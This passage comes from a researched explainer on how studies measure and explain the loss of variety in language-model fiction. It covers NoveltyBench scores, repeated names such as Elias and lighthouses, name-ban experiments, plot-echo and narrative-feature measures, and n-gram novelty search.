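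Most of the loss in the stories' variety of meaning happened before preference tuning. Training on example answers cut the Think path's mean distance by more than half and accounted for most of the rise in variety of wording, while preference tuning reduced the distance by only another 0.035. This complicates the explanation that raters' preferences narrow the output but doesn't refute it, because the two models that wrote the examples had been through tuning of their own, and Olmo may have copied its effects. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety not to take all their examples from one or two models.

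The Vendi Score and the mean distance agree closely in the table, but both come from the same embeddings, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The NLI scores hardly change. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the tuned models still write logically distinct stories. Another explanation is that the fifth sentence of one story rarely implies or contradicts the fifth sentence of another, so almost any set of stories will score about 1.

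The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their training included no reward for creative writing, so it changed the fiction little.

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and planning each story in advance might make the stories more alike. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the mean distance between the final version's stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540. Suppressing the reasoning had no such benefit on average tasks, and it made the model much worse at mathematics and programming.

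The study has two gaps that matter for fiction. First, it leaves open whether base and tuned stories differed in length. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on using varied prompts to get varied writing, lists text length as a possible confound for embedding distances. Tasks with longer outputs did not consistently have more variety, but that comparison is between tasks, not between base and tuned stories. Second, the study compares tuned models with a base model and not with people, so it shows how much variety the model lost but not how much it should have had.

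### Models that are too varied

The general pattern appeared before Olmo 3. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, who found that preference tuning with reinforcement learning made a model's summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. They found no meaningful difference for general instructions, so even in this early evidence the effect depended on the task.

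Skobelev and colleagues argue that a model's answers can also vary too much. They measure the collision probability, which is the probability that two independent samples match. If a model names its lighthouse keeper Elias with probability 0.6, Tom with 0.3 and Ngozi with 0.1, two stories share a name with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The inverse, about 2.2, is the effective number of names. They then divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it should resemble. If two human writers chose the same name 5% of the time, the ratio would be 9.2. A ratio above 1 means the model varies too little, and one below 1 means it varies too much. For long texts, which almost never match exactly, average similarity replaces exact matching.

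On opinion surveys, three of the four small instruction-tuned models tested repeated answers more than real respondents did, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote programs with more varied structures than human programmers did, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Further training on human answers moved the median ratios toward 1 from both sides.

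The models showed more variety than humans only in computer code, where the comparison favored the models. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong solutions. Still, human variety is also the right target for fiction. A higher diversity score is an improvement only up to that level, and finding the level requires human stories for the same prompts.

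### Counting different answers

A user can't tell from a mean distance of 0.20 how many different stories to expect from ten requests. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tried to count them directly in *NoveltyBench*. It has 1,100 prompts that should get different answers from different people. They wrote 100 of these, including "Tell me a riddle" and a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, and took the other 1,000 from users' conversations with ChatGPT.

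NoveltyBench counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. To apply this rule at scale, NoveltyBench uses a classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labeled pairs of answers. On another 100 hand-labeled pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time.

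The software then sorts a model's answers into groups called equivalence classes. The first answer starts a class. The software compares each later answer with one random member of each existing class and adds the answer to the first class that matches. If no class matches, the answer starts a new one. The score, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k answers. If ten lighthouse stories consist of seven about Elias in the storm, two about a ghost ship and one about a mayoral election, distinct_10 is 3.

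Classifier errors can distort this count. As a rough check, suppose the classifier has a 21% chance of getting each comparison wrong, independently of the others. Ten equivalent answers would then form about two classes on average, and ten different answers only about five. One model averaged 6.74 classes, more than the five expected under this assumption, so real errors probably cluster in borderline cases. Even so, a score near 2 may mean that a model gave essentially the same answer every time.

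A second score adds quality. It models a user who reads one answer and then asks for another with probability p, called patience, which Zhang, Diddee and colleagues set at 0.8. The first answer gets a weight of 1, the second 0.8, the third 0.64 and so on. A reward model rates each answer's quality, u, from 1 to 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier one counts as 0:

utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × u_i, summed over the answers that are new.

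For example, suppose three answers have qualities of 8, 8 and 6, and the second repeats the first. The weighted sum is 8 + 0 + 3.84 = 11.84. Multiplying this by the fraction in front, 0.2/0.488 or about 0.41, gives a utility of 4.9. If the second answer had been new, the utility would be 7.5.

The 2025 results cover 20 models, and developers have since replaced the leading ones. These are a few of the scores for ten answers per prompt:

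| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility of 2.36 is barely above the 2.24 that a model would get by giving one perfect answer ten times. Llama 3.2 1B's answers varied the most, but its utility was low because many of them were poor. The people who built the benchmark also answered the 100 prompts they had written, with eight answers for each. Although they all worked or studied at one university, their answers were more varied than most of the models' answers.

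Zhang, Diddee and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family tend to give less varied answers. The Gemma models fit this pattern well, but it is less clear in other families. GPT-4o gave slightly more varied answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3.1 405B gave more varied answers than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The researchers also found that models could produce more variety when a user asked for a different answer with the earlier ones still in the conversation. Independent samples measure the variety across users who make the same request, and a single user who keeps asking for different answers may get more.

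More recent papers mostly use NoveltyBench to test methods for increasing variety. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, changed preference tuning so that it could give an answer extra weight for its embedding distance from other answers, its novelty, its improbability and its quality. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) called this the best method so far on the benchmark and reported that its own method, which adds varied context to the prompt, raised GPT-4o mini's count by 28%.

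The evidence on newer models covers ideas but not stories. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its experiments in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the default prompt, the model's ideas fell short of human variety by roughly twice as much as GPT-4o's had. Asking the model to answer as various personas still helped. So the low 2025 scores are out of date as a ranking, but the problem they measured persisted a year later.

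### Similarity within and between models

NoveltyBench tests each model alone. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, also compares models with each other, and it found high similarity both among one model's answers and between different models' answers. Its 100 requests came from Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. GPT-4o sorted the collection into overlapping categories, and 58% of the requests asked for creative content, so a lack of variety affects a large part of what people use chatbots for.

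Changing the sampling method reduced repetition only a little. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which prevents gibberish at high temperatures by discarding tokens much less likely than the top choice. The most extreme repetition became rarer, but 61% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8, and 81% were above 0.7.

The overlap between models sometimes extended to exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a short description of a line of iPhone cases, and they shared other phrases too. Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check.

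Product descriptions and mottos leave less room for variety than fiction does. Human answers to the same request are a better reference point than random pairs. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) provides such answers for fiction. It reports distances at half their usual values. Converted back to the usual scale, the average similarity between human stories for the same Reddit prompt was about 0.41, compared with 0.75 for stories by an instruction-tuned Llama model. The study used different embeddings from the *Artificial Hivemind* study, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that much of the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 comes from sharing a prompt, and that model answers are still substantially more alike than human answers to the same prompt.

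### Variety among good outputs

Wrong or incoherent outputs can differ from each other in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will often look less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues measured this effect on six tasks where software can check the answers, by computing embedding distance both for all 16 outputs and for only the correct ones. On one set of programming problems, the base model's mean distance was 0.411 for all its programs but only 0.123 for those that worked. Variety among correct programs made up less than 10% of the variety that tuning removed on these problems. The share was between 57% and 64% for mathematics and 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set format, so how much of the lost variety was real alternatives rather than errors depends on the task.

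Fiction has no answer key, so researchers have to set a quality threshold instead. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among their high-quality outputs. This finding and the Olmo 3 results can both be true, although they seem to conflict. For example, a base model might write 16 stories, of which four are readable, each with a different plot. A tuned model might write 16 readable stories with six plots between them. The base model's stories would differ more on average, even counting only the readable ones, but the tuned model would give the reader six different plots instead of four. Which model is more diverse depends on whether the user cares about the typical difference between two good stories or the number of different good stories in a batch.

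Filtering answers by quality works well only if the quality score is accurate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared an ordinary tuned model with BACo, a method that changes how a model generates text to make its output more varied. On NoveltyBench prompts, their automatic quality scores were nearly the same, at 5.93 for the tuned model and 5.85 for BACo. Four expert raters gave them 2.83 and 4.04. The raters also preferred BACo's outputs for diversity, but they often disagreed about diversity (Fleiss's kappa of 0.27).

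The most direct evidence about fiction comes from Solati Dehkordi and Lampos. They trained a model, which they call DivLM, to vary its stories in genre, tone, style (mostly description, action or dialogue) and names, rewarding variety only in stories that met a quality threshold. A language model labeled the stories, and its labels matched those of human annotators 90% of the time, close to the 92% agreement between annotators. The Llama model's ten stories for a prompt covered on average about two of nine genres before this training and between three and four afterward.

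They compared DivLM with two earlier methods, DQO and DDPO, applied to the same Llama model. Three people read sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts and rated each set's quality and diversity from 1 to 5. The distances in the table are on the halved scale.

| Method | Embedding distance | Human rating of diversity | Human rating of quality | Share of stories complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
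| DQO | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 | 98% |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 | 2% |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 | 99% |

DDPO's stories were the most varied by embedding distance, slightly ahead of DivLM's and far ahead of DQO's, but the human readers judged them barely more varied than DQO's. Almost none of the DDPO stories reached an ending, and many included comments about the writing task. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people are reluctant to call a set of bad stories diverse, even if the stories differ.

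That reading is plausible, but with only three methods to compare, the experiment can't distinguish it from another. Five unfinished stories may really offer a reader less variety, because they have no endings that could differ. In that case the readers judged diversity correctly and the embeddings measured differences that don't matter. A better test would have people rate the variety in sets of equally polished stories with known differences in plot, then rate the same sets with the prose made worse.

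In another experiment, they trained a second version of DivLM with embedding distance as the reward for variety. Its embedding distance rose to 0.230, about the same as the standard DivLM's, and its genres and names became more varied. But its score for variety of tone was 0.36, hardly different from the original Llama model's 0.35, and its score for variety of style fell from 0.29 to 0.24. The standard DivLM scored 0.67 for tone and 0.64 for style. Apparently, stories can be far apart in embedding space because their subjects differ, even when they share the same somber, descriptive manner. Embedding distance may therefore not measure what readers mean when they complain that a model always sounds the same.

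### Tests with known differences

Researchers can test a diversity measure by checking whether it correctly ranks sets of texts whose order of diversity they already know. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 measures this way on sets of four short sentences. Every sentence in a set had to use the same few words, such as "dog", "couple" and "park". In some sets, they replaced sentences with paraphrases of others, which should lower the diversity.

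One type of set contained two sentences and a paraphrase of each, a realistic version of the two identical pairs in the worked example. The mean embedding distance was 0.20 for these sets, down from 0.27 for sets of four independently written sentences. A version of the Vendi Score that is more sensitive to rare items fell from 2.67 to 2.08, close to the ideal answer of 2. The Chamfer distance, which averages each text's distance to its nearest neighbor, fell from 0.20 to 0.03. This measure is very sensitive to near-copies because a text with one close copy in the set adds almost nothing to the average, however far away the other texts are.

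They also had GPT-4o rate which of two sets was more diverse and checked how often each measure agreed with it. GPT-4o's ratings are an imperfect standard, since they matched those of human annotators about 81% of the time. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss's kappa of 0.45). On the main dataset, measures based on embeddings agreed with GPT-4o 72% to 81% of the time, distinct-4 agreed 62% to 69% of the time, and self-BLEU was close to chance, at 48% to 53%.

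Self-BLEU did poorly overall, but its accuracy varied with the quality of the text. For sentences written by GPT-4 Turbo, it agreed with the ratings 74% of the time when both sets were of good quality but only 28% of the time when both were of low quality. The low-quality sets included shuffled words and deliberate nonsense, which break up repeated phrases. The embedding-based measures agreed with the ratings much more often in those comparisons. On another dataset, where models had to explain why a statement made no sense, the two kinds of measure did about equally well.

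Embedding distance also rated nonsense as more diverse. Its mean was 0.27 for the ordinary sentences and 0.42 for grammatical sentences that made no sense, which might, for example, put the park on a leash. All 12 measures gave the low-quality sets higher diversity scores on average than the good ones. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala conclude that any evaluation of diversity should also consider quality, as the short-story study suggests too.

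Older tests used human judgments directly. In 2021, Tevet and Berant published sets of texts that people had written to be more or less diverse, along with a procedure for testing diversity measures on them. A measure's score is the accuracy of the best single cutoff for separating the high-diversity sets from the low-diversity ones. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used this test for a new measure based on how predictable each text becomes to a language model that has read the others. The new measure was 4 to 21 percentage points less accurate than a standard sentence-embedding measure, so embeddings remain a strong baseline. However, the test has a flaw that matters for fiction. In one dataset, the low-diversity sets consist of paraphrases of surprising, dramatic endings, so a measure based on surprise can give a high diversity score to a single ending told several ways.

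Sorting texts into groups may come closer to how people think about variety. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), three annotators sorted short scientific hypotheses into clusters of similar ideas. Across ten batches, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.98 with an automatic count. But there were only ten batches, and they came from very different conditions, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Judging whether two hypotheses make the same claim is also easier than judging whether two stories are the same, because stories can share only a plot, or only a name and a last line.

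## Repeated names, settings and plots

A single similarity score can't show whether two stories share a name, a setting or a plot. Some researchers therefore count characters, settings, plot events and styles of narration separately.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Models repeatedly write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and collected 1,000 stories from each model for each prompt. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse, 48.1% a keeper and 26.5% an Elias.

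To find the most repeated elements, another model listed the first names, settings and professions in every story. Words used by fewer than half of the models were dropped, and the list was cut off where adding more words would cover few additional stories. That left 11 words: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories.

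Part of that figure comes from the method, since some 11 elements will cover more of any collection of stories than others do. In 272,600 stories that people posted on Reddit's writing-prompts forum, the same words appear in at most 1.4%. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because the words came from the models' stories and the Reddit writers were answering many different prompts. A better test would ask thousands of people to "write a story" and count how many of their stories contain the 11 elements most common among them, though it seems unlikely that half of them would choose a lighthouse.

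The combined figure also hides large differences among the models. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

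Lighthouses recur in stories from all four models, but the most common name is Elias in Gemini's, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. Claude rarely used any of the three names, but it gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Hamilton and Mimno report, without giving figures, that larger models and more complex prompts produced similar behavior. Earlier models also showed narrowing. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different perspectives.

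Olmo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno searched it for the source of the 11 words. Published novels and web text rarely contain them. Elias, for example, is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in recent novels. The words are more common in the data that developers used to train the base model further, but only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories there contain any of them. The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Most of the other stories were of quite different kinds, including fan fiction, video-game stories and adult material.

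They conclude that frequency alone can't explain the lighthouses. They suspect that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave only safe, generic stories, but didn't test this.

Frequency may still explain part of the pattern if training exaggerates small differences. In Olmo's post-training stories, Elara is 2.0 times as common as Elias, and Elias is 2.4 times as common as Mara. In the stories Olmo writes, those ratios are 7.4 and 10.5. Each new ratio is roughly the original raised to a power of about 2.7, the kind of sharpening that the analysis of typicality bias predicts. Three names are far too few to establish this, and the word "lighthouse" doesn't follow this pattern. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the training stories, but Olmo writes "lighthouse" seven times as often as "mayor".

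Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each preference pair. Comparing lighthouse rates between the preferred and rejected stories would be more informative, and retraining Olmo without the 3,053 stories would be even more informative.

### Banning the favorite names

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested ways to keep a language model from overusing its favorite character name, including forbidding the name. Twenty model versions wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. In the main experiment, every story had to include five given objects in a fixed order, while some extra runs left the objects out.

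Their measure is the collision probability again, here the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name, with a correction for small samples. If name i belongs to c_i characters, and there are N characters in total, then

SR = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The Slop Ratio is the probability that two different characters picked at random share a name. If five of ten characters are called Elias, three Mara, one Tom and one Ngozi, the ratio is (5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 0.29. Despite the word "slop", it is calculated without a list of bad names.

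They then split the ratio in two. The known part comes from names that made up at least 2% of the model's characters before any intervention, and the emergent part comes from all other names. If the model above were told to avoid Elias and Mara, it might write five characters called Silas and three called Wren instead. Counting only the banned names would make the intervention look completely successful, but the Slop Ratio would still be 0.29, all of it emergent.

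Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a similar effect when they told each model to avoid its own 20 most frequent names. Gemma 3 dropped Tiber, which it had used 68 times in about 200 stories, and wrote 44 characters called Hemlock. Ministral 3 replaced 30 characters called Elias with 42 called Veyra. Llama 3.3, which seldom names its characters, used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times when given the list of forbidden names, and its ratio rose from 0.028 to 0.081.

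This displacement, which they call the balloon effect, was only partial on average. Across 19 models, the known part of the repetition fell from 0.070 to 0.002 and the emergent part rose from 0.002 to 0.014, so the ban still removed more than three quarters of the repetition. The names also became stranger. In the English stories, the share of characters whose name appears in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%. Popularity among real parents doesn't explain the original favorites. In French, Leo is the most common name both for newborns and for the models' characters, but it accounts for 0.7% of births and 16.6% of characters.

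A vague instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. In a different procedure, the model first wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, and the software drew one set. This alone cut the ratio by 89%, and 43% of the English names were still in the birth records. The models evidently had many other names available but seldom used them when naming characters in the ordinary way.

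Changing the names had little effect on the rest of the stories. In a version of the procedure that also penalized names the model had already used, the average similarity between stories fell by only 0.013. Three readers compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. They showed no significant preference between ordinary stories and those from the strictest version of the procedure. But they preferred to read stories from a different method, in which a reviewing model prompted revisions when a name recurred too often. Excluding ties, those stories won 8 of 9 comparisons with ordinary stories. A ratio of zero isn't the right target, because human authors also reuse common names.

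### Echoes of a plot

In Kafka's very short story *Give It Up!*, a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 the story up to the policeman's reply and had it write 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them, the policeman sends the man down the second street on the left, and in 18, down the second on the right. Sixteen mention a bakery as a landmark.

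Each of these continuations is reasonable storytelling, and the wording varies, but plot elements repeat across them. Xu and colleagues designed the Sui Generis score to measure this repetition.

1. Cut a story into segments of equal length, such as 50 words.
2. After each cut, give a model the story so far and have it write 20 alternative continuations.
3. For each later segment of the original, ask GPT-4 whether each continuation contains a similar piece of plot, ignoring details such as names and dates. Let p_ij be the share of continuations that echo segment i when the model has seen the first j segments.
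4. Average the negative logarithms of these shares, with more weight on echoes that appear early:

SG_i = Σ 0.9^j × (−ln p_ij) / Σ 0.9^j, summed over every j smaller than i.

In the third segment of a hypothetical story, the keeper finds a letter in a bottle. If such a discovery appears in 5 of 20 continuations generated after the first segment and 10 of 20 generated after the second, the negative natural logarithms of these proportions are 1.39 and 0.69. Weighting them by 0.9 and 0.81 gives an average of 1.06, which is the segment's score. A higher score means a more unusual piece of plot.

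The negative logarithm of 0 is infinite, so a segment that no continuation echoes needs a substitute score, which appears to be 13.82, the negative logarithm of one in a million. With 20 continuations, a single echo each time lowers the score to 3.00. One "yes" from GPT-4 can therefore change a segment's score by more than the entire range of scores among segments that have echoes.

Xu and colleagues scored stories by people, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 for 50 Reddit prompts and 50 summaries of television episodes. The human stories scored much higher, by more than 6 points in the comparison with LLaMA-3. This comparison favors the human stories because the continuations came from a model. A model's own story is compared with more samples from the same source, but a person's story is not. If one person had written twenty continuations, they might have echoed that person's story too.

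A second test partly addresses this objection. When GPT-4 supplied the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 for the television summaries and 1.6 for the Reddit stories. Another company's model could therefore predict much of LLaMA-3's plotting, but not the human plots. The test still doesn't measure how often people repeat each other.

The validation against human readers is encouraging but small. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's similarity judgments correlated at 0.85 with those of four people, compared with 0.50 for embeddings and 0.33 for self-BLEU. Four people also rated how surprising they found 159 segments of LLaMA-3's stories. The score correlated with their average rating at 0.55, which is higher than any one rater's correlation with the average of the other three. When LLaMA-3 paraphrased ten human stories without changing their plots, the scores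 fell by only 4%, so the score seems to depend more on events than on wording.

Xu and colleagues also found that in model stories the score often drops sharply right after a peak, which they link to rushed endings. The average size of these drops, beyond a threshold, was 7 to 9 percentage points larger than in human stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues wrongly cite this difference in pacing as a sevenfold to ninefold gap in plot diversity.

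The method takes a lot of computation, about 910 model calls for a 500-word story, and it can be gamed. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 candidates for each segment of one story and kept the highest-scoring one each time. The resulting story matched a human story when they scored it with 20 continuations, but scored 6.4 points lower than the human story with 100, which can detect rarer echoes.

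### Questions about how a story works

The plot score can flag a predictable event, but it doesn't show what kind of storytelling makes the event predictable. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared published short stories with model stories on 304 features, which cover plot (such as whether the protagonist's choices resolve it), time, character, setting and the narrator's behavior.

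The dataset began with 10,272 short stories from published anthologies. Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred a writing prompt from each one, and five models each wrote a story from that prompt. The models refused 24 times, which left 61,608 stories, including the human originals, with an average length of about 4,750 words.

GPT-5.1 found the features by comparing outlines of 600 of the stories. It proposed 408 questions with fixed answers, such as "How often does the narrative jump across time?", and merging near-duplicates reduced them to 304. Gemini 3 Flash then answered every question for every story, and Russell and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human stories from model stories using only these answers.

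They report its performance as macro-F1. For each class of story, precision is the share of the classifier's labels for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the human and AI classes. Plain accuracy would be misleading because there are five AI stories for every human one. A classifier that labeled every story AI would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 45%.

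The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% using 257 features, none of them stylistic. With stylistic features included it reached 96.0%, and with only 30 core features it reached 84.8%. Software that uses the raw text does better, at over 99%. Narrative features are therefore not needed for detection, but they are useful because each one describes a habit that a reader can recognize.

| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
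|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 38% | 81% |
| The text names emotions explicitly | 29% | 8% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |
| The narrator addresses the reader | 28% | 7% |

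Human stories also contain more flashbacks and jumps in time, though a tidy plot isn't necessarily a worse one. None of these features identifies a model story by itself (about half of the human narrators explain the theme too), so the classifier combines many moderate differences.

These habits remain when the prose is edited. Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the clichés, redundant explanations and purple prose in 278 of its stories, and the macro-F1 for these stories fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Models also differ. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources.

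A classifier could separate the two groups even if the model stories were as varied as the human ones, as long as they differed in some consistent way, so variety needs separate evidence. Russell and colleagues turned each story's answers into a list of numbers and found that the human stories lay on average 33.2 units from the center of their group, compared with 27.4 for a single model's stories. The human stories were therefore about a fifth more spread out.

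The human story was the rarest of the six versions for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. But rarity was measured as distance from the most similar stories in the collection, and five sixths of the collection came from models that write in similar ways. A human story would therefore score as rare even if human authors were no more varied than models.

The prompts may also exaggerate some of the gaps, because the human authors never saw them. A prompt that summarizes a premise is unlikely to include that the original opens at a funeral and works backward, so a model that tells the events in order may just be filling in what the prompt left out. Professional anthologies are also a more demanding human baseline than Reddit posts.

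### What the prompt contributes

Some similarity between stories comes from the prompt. In the *Echoes in AI* experiment, prompts that led GPT-4 to write predictable plots tended to lead people to write them too, with a correlation of 0.48 between GPT-4's scores and people's.

Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, examined the prompt's role using 51,240 of the model stories from *StoryScope* and 213 of its features. The distance between two stories runs from 0, when all their features match, to 1. For each pair of models, D_same is the average distance between their stories for the same prompt. D_matched is the average distance between one model's story for that prompt and the other model's stories for the three most similar prompts. The Residual Convergence Index is then

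RCI = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched.

If stories for similar prompts are 0.50 apart and stories for the same prompt are 0.30 apart, the index is 0.40. The actual average was 0.409. When Sedaghat Payam left out the features most closely related to each prompt, the average fell only to 0.406. This check is weak because it removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt.

The formula doesn't support reading 0.409 as the convergence that remains after removing the prompt's effect. If two models wrote much the same lighthouse story for every prompt, D_same and D_matched would be equally small, and the index would be 0 even though the stories were nearly identical. Two models that followed every detail of their prompts would get a high index. Sedaghat Payam also warns that the index doesn't measure a tendency independent of prompts.

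The index fell as the matched prompts became more similar, from 0.250 for the 690 prompts with a close match to 0.174 for the 383 with a very close one. One would expect this if details of the prompt make the stories alike, although the prompts with close matches may also be unusual in other ways.

The feature labels matter as much as the prompts. Sedaghat Payam relabeled the stories for 40 prompts on 14 features by reviewing an AI system's suggestions, and the index fell from 0.380 to 0.187. The new labels matched the *StoryScope* labels in 85.5% of stories on whether the narration was in first, second or third person, but in only 28.5% on how much initiative the protagonist takes. One person's labels don't prove the originals wrong, and Russell and colleagues found strong agreement between people and Gemini on 240 labels (a kappa of 0.84). Still, the disagreement is large enough to warrant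 caution about the exact size of any gap in the more interpretive features.

### A default story and a range of stories

A model's default story is the one it tends to write when the prompt leaves most choices open. Its range is the variety it can produce from different prompts and openings. "Write a story" tests almost only the default, and small changes to the prompt can change the result. In the study of character names, removing the five required objects raised the share of near-duplicate stories from 38% to 71%. Giving Qwen 3.5 the objects as pictures instead of words cut its Slop Ratio from 0.135 to 0.014, but did not change Gemma 3's.

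Ghods, Liu and colleagues, in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, went further and argued that homogenization is mostly a "cold-start problem". They had four models, including GPT-4o, respond to 100 Reddit prompts that each had several human stories, and write the second halves of 100 other human stories after being given the first halves.

On the bare prompts, the human stories were clearly more varied in wording, style and meaning. On the continuations, the gap in meaning disappeared, and the models' style varied more than the human authors' did. Giving the models 30% or 70% of the story instead of half made little difference. Ghods and colleagues report that a source of randomness increased diversity as effectively as human-written context. The models still repeated more phrases and wrote more cheerful stories than the human authors did.

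However, the experiment changed two things at once. The first task compares stories that share a prompt, while the second compares continuations of 100 different openings. Texts with 100 different subjects will look varied even if the model continues each opening in the most predictable way. The embedding models also processed only the first 256 or 512 tokens of each text, which left out most of each longer story. Ghods and colleagues wrote the paper for a class, and they consider the results more informative about flaws in similarity measures than about homogenization.

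Even when GPT-4 was given most of Kafka's story about the policeman, half of its continuations included the second street on the left. Different openings lead a model to different stories, which helps writers who bring their own material, but two people who bring the same opening may still get the same next scene.

Some habits also persist across very different subjects. The *StoryScope* prompts averaged about 84 words and came from more than 10,000 different stories, yet the models' narrators kept explaining the theme. The prompts varied what the stories were about but mostly left open how to tell them, so even this result may show only what the models do by default. To test their range directly, researchers could ask people and models to continue the same openings several times each, with and without instructions to leave the theme unstated or tell the events out of order.

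## Novelty against existing text

A model can repeat itself without copying published text. For example, the name Elias is far more common in models' stories than in recent novels. Conversely, a model that recited twenty different published stories would score well on diversity measures without writing anything new.

To detect copying from existing text, researchers measure n-gram novelty, the degree to which a text's word sequences are absent from or rare in a reference corpus (a large collection of existing writing). Comparing a model's answers only with each other, as NoveltyBench does, can't detect this copying. Nearly all sequences of two or three words already exist somewhere and nearly all long ones don't, so the informative lengths start at about four or five words.

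### Searching trillions of words

The *Infini-gram* search engine (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) finds phrases using a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. Reading through a trillion words for each search would take far too long, and listing every phrase in advance would take too much space. According to the paper, a table of only the five-token sequences in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes.

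Suppose the whole corpus is "the keeper lit the lamp and the keeper slept", with the words numbered from 1 to 9. Sorting the positions alphabetically by the text that begins at each one gives 6, 2, 8, 5, 3, 9, 1, 7, 4. The phrase "the keeper" begins at positions 1 and 7, which are neighbors in the list. The occurrences of any phrase form a single block like this, so the software only has to find where the block starts and ends. It checks the middle of the list, determines which half the phrase must be in, and repeats this on that half. For 1.4 trillion positions, about 41 steps are enough to find each end.

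The index for that corpus takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine built it in two days. Counting how often a phrase appears takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is.

### The Creativity Index

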